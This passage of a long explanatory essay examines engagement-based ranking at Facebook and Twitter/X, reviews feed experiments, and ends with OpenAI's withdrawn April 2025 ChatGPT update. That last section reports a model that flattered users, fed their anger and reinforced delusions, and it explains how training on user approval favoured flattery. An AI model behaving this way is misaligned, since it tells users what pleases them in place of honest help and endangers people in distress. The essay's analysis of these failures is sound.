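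The evidence that users' welfare improved is weaker. When Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse, although users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Facebook's 2018 survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being after a major ranking change, which may have been this one.

That fall Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain. A BuzzFeed post listing things that white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's articles about self-care and animals hardly spread. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

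BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had a self-interested reason to object. But in November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when their comments were more negative, and that the problem extended to other popular publishers. This is a correlation, and posts about contentious subjects might attract both clicks and hostile comments under any ranking. The researcher was more worried about how publishers would respond once they noticed the pattern, and predicted that some would choose profit over their audience's well-being.

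In April 2019, Facebook staff who had spoken to European political parties reported a similar change. One Polish party's social media team said it had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and blamed the new ranking. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "ultimately 'you use what works'".

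Outside data support only part of the Polish story. Stars and Stripes (2021), republishing a Washington Post report, describes an analysis by Dominik Batorski, founder of the social media analytics firm Sotrender. The main parties' negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018 than before. But Civic Platform, then in opposition, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the main page of the governing Law and Justice party became more positive after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the conflict between the parties takes place elsewhere. His data suggest that negative posts did better after the change, but not that the major parties generally responded by becoming more negative.

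Even so, publishers and parties had an obvious reason to adapt, which explains how a metric chosen for users' welfare could drift away from it. In 2017, Facebook's engineers studied comments on posts written under the old ranking. Once comments brought a larger audience, anyone who wanted reach could start a fight to get them, so a long thread became weaker evidence that friends had enjoyed talking to each other. This is the adversarial case of Goodhart's law, and an ordinary A/B test is badly suited to catching it. Facebook tested the new ranking on a subset of users three times before launch, but publishers had little reason to change what they wrote while most users still had the old feed, so the tests could hardly show what publishers would do after launch.

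### How much the ranking explains

A Facebook spokesman told the Journal, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." In a memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, the company argued that US political polarization began rising decades before social media existed, that it has fallen in a number of countries where many people use social media, and that polarizing content also circulates on messaging apps that have no ranking.

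This is a reasonable answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarization as a whole, but the memo does not rebut the narrower claim by Facebook's staff that the feed rewarded publishers and parties for being divisive. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that changing what participants saw in their feeds for three months in 2020 did not notably affect their political attitudes. These experiments don't rebut the staff's claim either, because they changed only individual users' feeds while publishers kept writing for all the other users.

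The internal documents are strong evidence of which weights Facebook used, what its staff believed and which proposals its managers rejected, but weaker evidence of how the ranking affected people. Press accounts of the documents rarely give the size of an effect or its margin of error, and the parties' statements are recollections by people who wanted more reach. The public record is also incomplete. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, includes a batch of the documents but omits two parts of a series on the MSI metric because they contained sensitive information.

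Independent researchers have mostly had to infer the effects of ranking changes from their timing. Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, tracked how Americans engaged with 1,231 news sites from 2017 to 2020. They found two shifts, which they link to major News Feed updates, in which the news that liberals and conservatives engaged with moved further apart and its average quality fell. Engagement rose in the first shift but fell in the second, so lower-quality news did not always come with more engagement. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, found that shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more often. They say only that it "seems possible" that the ranking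 was responsible.

Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) report in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* that politics took up a larger share of content after the 2018 change because there was less non-political content. They studied posts from the pages and groups that about 1,100 Americans followed, so they measured what was available to those users, not what Facebook put in their feeds.

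*Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) studied news organizations in six countries and found that negative posts about politics received about 17% fewer reactions and 18% fewer comments than other political posts. This is compatible with the Facebook researcher's finding about BuzzFeed, because a cheerful list can still attract angry comments. But it makes it less likely that publishers could gain reach simply by posting more negative news.

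### The angry reaction, from five points to zero

Facebook's clearest reversal was on the angry reaction. The Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) dates the reaction's weight of five points, compared with one for a like, to 2017. At the time, Facebook was telling the news site Mashable that reactions counted only "a little more than likes". One employee warned early on that favoring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that this was possible.

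Facebook lowered the weight of every emoji reaction to four in 2018 and to 1.5 in early 2020. In September 2020 it cut the weight of "angry" to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two.

Facebook's data scientists had found by 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. The company delayed acting because managers were reluctant to rank emotions. Some employees defended anger as a core human emotion, or pointed out that protest movements against corrupt governments might depend on it. Later research found that users disliked receiving angry reactions to their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. The team also considered public relations, and asked the communications department whether a weight of zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend, according to a July 2020 planning document that Metz quotes.

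After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook was unaffected. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off after all, but they give no figures for these effects. Facebook also changed other parts of the metric at about the same time. For instance, it stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed. It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement came from the change to the angry reaction alone.

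Critics thought the Post had overstated the importance of anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that Facebook gave all the emoji reactions the same weight, and the Cato Institute added that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". The weekly totals in the Post's own article are consistent with that ratio: 63 billion likes, 11 billion loves and 429 million angry reactions. At five points each, the loves come to 55 billion points and the angry reactions to about 2 billion, less than 2% of the points from all three. Anger may still have mattered a lot for the posts where it was concentrated, but its small share of the total may explain why removing its points did not reduce activity on Facebook.

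Comments were a larger part of the problem. In the example above, suppose all the school post's emoji reactions are angry and all the garden photo's are loves. Under the September 2020 reaction weights, with comments still at 15 and 30, the school post falls from 680 points to 580 and the garden photo from 260 to 230, so the school post still ranks first by a wide margin.

Demoting harmful posts after scoring them did not reliably solve this. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts reached a billion. If Facebook cut one of those scores in half, the post would still appear at the top of the feed.

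Staff also proposed changing how the feed treated reshares. Under "downstream MSI", a post ranked higher if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for political and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. According to her notes, he was open to testing this, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Two years earlier he had introduced MSI as a change that would benefit users while reducing engagement somewhat, but this proposal to protect users could go ahead only if it did not reduce MSI much.

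In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of News Feed ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

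## Twitter and the feed experiments: whether engagement ranking served users

Facebook's internal documents don't establish how much the feed affected people. Academic researchers have tested this more directly by comparing feeds ranked for engagement with other feeds. They have good evidence that engagement ranking shows people political posts they say they don't want, but much less evidence that it makes people unhappy or turns them against their political opponents.

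### What Twitter users said about the tweets chosen for them

Twitter, which became X in July 2023, ranked its default feed by predicted engagement, much as X does now. Users could also choose a reverse-chronological feed of tweets from the accounts they followed.

In February 2023 Smitha Milli and five colleagues compared the two feeds for 806 American users and published the results in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each participant, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then went through all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged which emotions the author expressed, reported which emotions they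 felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets in any order, so comparing the ranked feed with a chronological feed of the accounts they follow separates the ranking's effect from their own choices. The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

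| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked feed's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. They left readers feeling worse about their opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). These results held up after a correction for testing 26 outcomes. Using the language model GPT-4 to judge the tweets' content gave similar results, so the participants' own biases probably don't explain the pattern.

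Readers felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness with the ranked feed, an increase in all four emotions in the survey. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention and a pleasant feed should bring people back.

Participants liked the ranked feed slightly better overall, but they liked its political tweets less (last row of the table). To illustrate the sizes, suppose that readers wanted 40% of the chronological tweets, did not want 30% and were indifferent to the rest. If these answers are scored as 1, −1 and 0, the drop of 0.18 standard deviations for political tweets is equivalent to 7 or 8 in every 100 changing from wanted to unwanted. The overall gain of 0.06 standard deviations is equivalent to 2 or 3 in every 100 changing from unwanted to wanted.

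Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, a clear success by that measure. By users' own account, however, the ranked feed served them hardly better than sorting tweets by time, and worse on politics. This is direct evidence of a gap between engagement and stated preference.

The study is a snapshot of about twenty tweets per person. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% versus 43%). The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because Twitter's recommendations had influenced whom people followed. A reader who feels worse about the other party just after reading a tweet may not still feel that way a week later.

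### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the survey answers to build an alternative feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more, then selected the ten highest-scoring tweets. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in Twitter's feed, and they made readers happier.

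However, almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the alternative feed also did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform goes wrong by serving the user's impulsive side. These results suggest that a preference for one's own political side is partly reflective, since people expressed it when asked to consider each tweet. A feed can therefore give users what they want on reflection and still do little for public debate. An earlier study of Facebook found the opposite for groups defined by race or religion, where ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group.

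There may be a way around this. Tweets could receive only three possible scores, so many tied, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they instead broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. They also had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them selected by Twitter for engagement, whereas a platform with millions of tweets could look for civil ones from the other side.

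*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) surveyed young American adults and had them arrange feeds. It likewise recommends using stated preferences alongside engagement ranking. Neither study had people use such a feed for months, so it remains unclear whether they would keep using it.

### Replies to posts that users dislike

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) suggest that replies partly explain why a system that learns from users' behavior chooses political posts they don't want. They collected feeds from 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label the values each post expressed, using a standard list of 19 basic values that includes tradition, security and caring. They then compared each person's own ranking of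 these values with the values common in posts from followed accounts, and with the values that X's ranking amplified.

People's values matched those of the accounts they followed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The correlation between their values and those X amplified was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans. In a replication, it was slightly positive for Republicans. The mismatch is therefore modest, and it may not exist for Republicans.

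Participants mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that conflicted with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions, but in code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. At that maximum, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total score if all the other reactions were likes. People who argue with posts they dislike would thus lead the system to show them more such posts, much as Facebook users did when they commented to complain.

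This explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers recorded 961 reactions from 149 people, and the finding about replies rests on roughly 65 of them. Epstein and colleagues say that no experiment has yet tested the mechanism. If they are right, the problem is one heavily weighted signal, and a formula built on likes and reposts would come closer to users' values while still ranking by engagement.

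### Taking the ranking away on Facebook and Instagram

To find out whether the feed harmed anyone, researchers need to change people's feeds and measure the effects, because a gap in stated preference doesn't show harm. In the best-known attempt, during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that this substantially cut the time people spent on both platforms.

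The chronological feed was not clearly healthier. On both platforms it showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook it also showed them less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the researchers hypothesized that a chronological feed would reduce polarization over political issues. They found no significant change in issue polarization, political knowledge, or affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other.

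Meta and the journal *Science* drew opposite conclusions from the research. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented it as favorable to the company. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* quotes a reply from Natalie Jomini Stroud, who helped lead the academic team: "The conclusions of these papers don't support all of those statements." *Science* published the research under the headline "Wired to Split" and declined a request from Meta and outside researchers to add a question mark. Meagan Phelan, who worked on the package for the journal, told Meta that the findings suggested its algorithms were "an important part of what is keeping people divided".

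The experiment supports neither reading. If Facebook's ranking were keeping people divided, removing it should have made at least some difference, and the researchers detected none. But Stroud and her co-leader Joshua Tucker, quoted by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, said this may have been because three months is too short to undo years of use, or because people also get information elsewhere. The experiment also left publishers' incentives unchanged.

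According to *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, from UT Austin's Moody College, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote. But Meta still controlled the feed that served as the comparison. Around the start of November 2020, it introduced 63 emergency changes to make untrustworthy news less visible. University College Dublin, whose researcher Przemyslaw Grabowicz helped investigate the changes, reports that they cut views of misinformation by at least 24% and that Meta had reversed them by March 2021.

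People who kept the ranked feed therefore saw a cleaner version than usual for part of the experiment. This undermines the finding that the chronological feed carried more untrustworthy content, since the usual ranked feed might also have carried more. The cleaner feed may also have hidden a difference in attitudes, though its size is unknown.

### Switching X's algorithm on

If a ranked feed changes whom people follow, its influence could outlast the ranking, and switching the ranking off would then show little of its effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) by switching the ranking on for some users and off for others. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, without X's cooperation. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed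 and the rest the chronological one.

Switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked feed raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For instance, 25% of those switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization or which party people supported.

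The asymmetry may come from the accounts people followed. X's ranking promoted conservative posts and political activists, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists. The researchers found that these people's chronological feeds would then have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. People still follow the same accounts after the ranking is switched off, which could also explain why the Meta experiment found nothing.

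But users who had chosen a chronological feed may react differently from those who kept the default. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but could not adjust for personality. They also studied only one platform in one summer. The effect on opinions appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

This shift in opinion should not be counted as harm to users, because whether someone is worse off for caring more about immigration or less about Ukraine depends on one's politics. A ranking that moved people leftward would raise the same concern about influence. Well-being is the closest thing to a neutral measure, and Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on it in either direction. Their published figures for switching the ranking on imply a plausible range from 0.04 standard deviations better to 0.10 worse. That range excludes a large average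 harm over seven weeks, but not the effects below 0.05 standard deviations that ranking changes typically have.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Other researchers have kept the platform's ranking and reordered its results. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X for 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which *Science* published the following year. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as hostility toward the other party or support for political violence. Posts with at least four made up about a tenth of the average feed. Participants used X normally for three days. For the next week, a browser extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

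People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party about 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group, and people who saw more rated it about 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error are wide, and for those who saw fewer, the true effect could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. In surveys placed inside the feed, seeing fewer hostile posts also reduced anger by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by almost 4. By the final survey, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on emotions.

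The experiment shows that hostile posts affect how people feel about their opponents, but not that engagement ranking puts those posts in the feed. In the 2024 version of the paper, political posts received more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts received no more than moderate ones. This seems to conflict with Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter's ranking favored hostile tweets, although Twitter's formula and ownership policies may have changed between the two studies.

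Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 election. One alternative promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning and demoted insults and moral outrage. Another inserted articles from 95 credible news sources. Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and if these were independent, at least one would have a 40% chance of passing the usual significance threshold by luck. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues makes luck a less likely explanation.

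The new rankings did not affect well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.04 standard deviations. The decline was largest for the added news and for posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties. Users can therefore find a feed slightly worse even when it is better for society.

Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. Stray and colleagues point out that we therefore can't assume platforms have already maximized engagement, or that every improvement must reduce it. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so a platform that made the same changes everywhere might see larger effects.

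### From unwanted posts to harmed users

There is good evidence that engagement ranking shows people posts they say they don't want, particularly political posts on Twitter, but poor evidence that it has large average effects on their well-being. Gauthier's experiment, Stray's experiment and Facebook's 2018 survey of 100,000 people found no such effects, though they could easily have missed small effects or serious harm to particular groups.

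The evidence on polarization depends on what researchers changed. Replacing the ranking with a chronological feed had no detectable effect on affective polarization, but targeting hostile or divisive content changed it slightly. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports that in a controlled experiment outside real platforms, rewarding engagement and personalizing the ranking together polarized audiences. But Stray and colleagues warn that results from simulated platforms have been inconclusive and may not apply to real ones.

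Both kinds of study report on whether a feed made people "angry" or "colder toward the other party", which can cause confusion because they measured different things. Milli's audit measured reactions to single tweets, while the Meta experiment looked for changes in people's general attitudes after three months. People can react strongly and often without a lasting change in attitude, as the anger in Piccardi's experiment suggests.

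Piccardi and colleagues equate their 2-degree change with three years of rising polarization in the United States, and Stray and colleagues equate a 1.5-degree change with two and a half years. The arithmetic is correct, because the national average has risen by only about 0.6 degrees a year. But a reader who hears "three years of polarization" will probably imagine a change larger than 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

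People also cite experiments in which participants leave a platform altogether, although these can't isolate the effect of ranking.

The feed experiments look more like engagement rising while users' welfare stayed flat than like widespread harm. Twitter's ranking increased the time people spent on the site but barely improved their opinion of what they saw, and switching to X's ranking raised engagement with no detectable gain in well-being. If users gained nothing from the extra time, they lost the benefit of whatever else they would have done with it, which none of these experiments measured.

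## ChatGPT: the April 2025 update that users rated highly

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that test users had preferred to the alternatives and returned to more often. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

There are two detailed accounts of the episode. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained, tested and launched the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, adds details that OpenAI left out, including which metrics the winning version had raised. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously.

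### How a version called HH won

OpenAI began tracking ChatGPT usage closely in early 2023, when it hired an audience measurement company to count use by the hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the Times that this was controversial. Researchers cared whether a demonstration impressed people and asked why it would matter if anyone used it. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure, and Turley was overseeing an update to GPT-4o, the default model.

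Engineers trained many candidate versions in slightly different ways and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. They then ran an A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH also went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, by contrast, says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Staff may have discussed the problem without recording it as a reason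 to stop the launch. OpenAI launched HH despite these doubts.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

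### Training on approval and choosing by approval

OpenAI used user approval in two separate ways, which accounts of the episode often treat as one. It added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signal, which changed how the model behaved. It also used ratings, preferences and return visits to choose HH from the finished candidates and to justify launching it.

The evidence for the first comes mainly from OpenAI. It initially assessed that several changes, including some to memory and data freshness, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis, that OpenAI had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. Neither account gives the weights used in training.

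An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a reward based on user ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66, so training favors frankness. If they make up 40%, the scores are 0.68 and 0.72, and training favors flattery. If two changes each moved 20% of the weight to signals with this bias, an engineer who tested them separately would find no problem with either. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and then also evaluates the combined model.

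OpenAI had trained on other user feedback before it used thumbs ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published three days before the longer account, describes such ratings as a regular part of teaching its models. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) republished a Wall Street Journal report about another method, "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT asked users millions of times a day which of two answers they preferred, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distilled form of these choices.

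People who worked on GPT-4o before its release in May 2024 told the Wall Street Journal that versions trained heavily on these signals hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. But the model did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. One person described the effect on daily users as "like a 'wow' bump". GPT-4o could therefore attract many more users without becoming much more capable, though people may also have valued a clearer or warmer manner, which is a benefit in itself.

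These sources support the claim that return visits helped HH win, but none reports that OpenAI put return visits into the reward signal. OpenAI confirms that its A/B tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but the finding about daily return comes from the four employees. Neither account gives the size of the difference.

### Why the tests missed the problem

OpenAI ran broad automated tests before launch, including tests of math, coding, personality and general usefulness. None of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although its published rules for model behavior discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, so a chatbot that told an ordinary person their business plan was brilliant would pass. OpenAI researchers were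 also studying emotional reliance, but the company had not yet made their work part of the launch process.

The A/B test had a different weakness. It measured user approval, which OpenAI had also rewarded in training, so a model that had learned to please people without helping them any better would be expected to do well. The test could confirm that people liked HH, but OpenAI needed another measure, such as whether the advice was sound, to find out whether HH deserved their approval.

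Users may have complained so quickly because a person who enjoys one flattering answer notices the pattern after seeing twenty in a day. OpenAI similarly said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Most people may also have continued to like HH. An A/B test reports averages, whereas public complaints come from people who feel strongly, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute these complaints to OpenAI's "most vocal users". Neither OpenAI's account nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries's gives return rates for the days when everyone had HH, so it is unclear whether the metric would have fallen.

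The vibe check revealed the problem, but the staff who ran it could not block a launch. OpenAI called its decision to launch "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat personality and behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good.

### The March version stayed in place

The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted in a public post that recent updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back to an earlier version would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding.

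Facebook could set the weight of the angry reaction to zero without changing the rest of its formula. OpenAI had no equivalent setting, because the same training had produced both GG's coding ability and its manner. The company could change the system prompt or train a new model, but rolling back far enough to remove the flattery would also have removed the other improvements. GG therefore remained the default for hundreds of millions of people.

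OpenAI said that the April update introduced the additional thumbs reward, so that reward cannot explain the sycophancy of GG, which was released in March. LUPO and earlier uses of thumbs ratings may have contributed. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had warned that relying too much on user signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them because GPT-4o was so popular. The published accounts do not separate the effects of these signals, but researchers have tried to do so in controlled experiments on other models.

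### Mental health crises and OpenAI's estimates

In the spring and summer of 2025, some people who talked to ChatGPT for hours a day became convinced that they could speak to spirits or were living in a computer simulation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to the hospital, and three died. Several families have sued, and OpenAI reports that a court has coordinated mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California.

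The cases are good evidence that ChatGPT sometimes reinforced delusions and responded dangerously to people in distress. They can't be used to estimate how many crises it caused, because the reporters were looking for crises and had no comparison group. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would have had a crisis in those months regardless of what the chatbot told them. HH was the default for only about four days, so it can hardly explain crises that developed over weeks or months. GG and earlier versions are more relevant to those.

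OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the percentages of users who show signs of distress or unusual attachment. Platformer converted these into numbers of people, using OpenAI's figure of 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
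| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. For suicide, the message figure is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI warned that small changes in its method could change these estimates considerably. If 50 in every 100,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the software detected 40 of them but wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else, it would flag about 70 people, or 0.07%. About 30 of those 70 would be false alarms, and ten real cases would be missed.

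The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. OpenAI produced them after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, so they don't measure what happened under HH or GG. The same estimates for February, April and September would have been more useful, because a jump after the March update would have suggested that the model was a cause.

### From "less time" to a 5% target

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. In its August 2025 statement about what it optimizes ChatGPT for, OpenAI said it was also working on measures of real-world usefulness, beyond whether users liked an answer in the moment. It also began suggesting breaks during long sessions. OpenAI played down time spent as a measure in the statement, but it was still tracking return visits.

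GPT-5 came out that month and was less agreeable. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Many users found it cold and were upset that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o without warning. Platformer called the protest the largest user backlash in the company's history. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

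In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had also declared a Code Orange over sycophancy that spring.

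OpenAI could reach a target for daily users in several ways. If 100 people each use ChatGPT on 12 days of a 30-day month, it has 40 users on an average day, and a 5% increase would make 42. OpenAI could attract five more people with the same habits, or it could get the original 100 to come on an average of 12.6 days a month, either by helping them with more things or by making the chatbot harder to leave alone.

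Two months later, as Google's Gemini gained ground, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He wanted OpenAI at the top of rankings like LM Arena. According to the Wall Street Journal, he believed by then that the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on user signals. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence and that it balances this feedback with expert review.

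OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that later models had some of its warmth. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If ChatGPT had several hundred million daily users, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the number would be several times higher. Only paying customers could still choose GPT-4o, so the share of them who did was higher than 0.1%.

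The figures published since then mostly measure growth. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* (2026) reports that Altman told employees in early 2026 that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT had missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that OpenAI was struggling with subscriber cancellations. More recently, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion active users, 200 million of them gained in two months, and handled about one search-like query for every five on Google. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not explain how it made the search comparison. None of these figures measures how many users got what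 they came for, though cancellations are probably the most informative about user welfare, since subscribers have to decide whether the product is worth its price.

### OpenAI's rules on engagement

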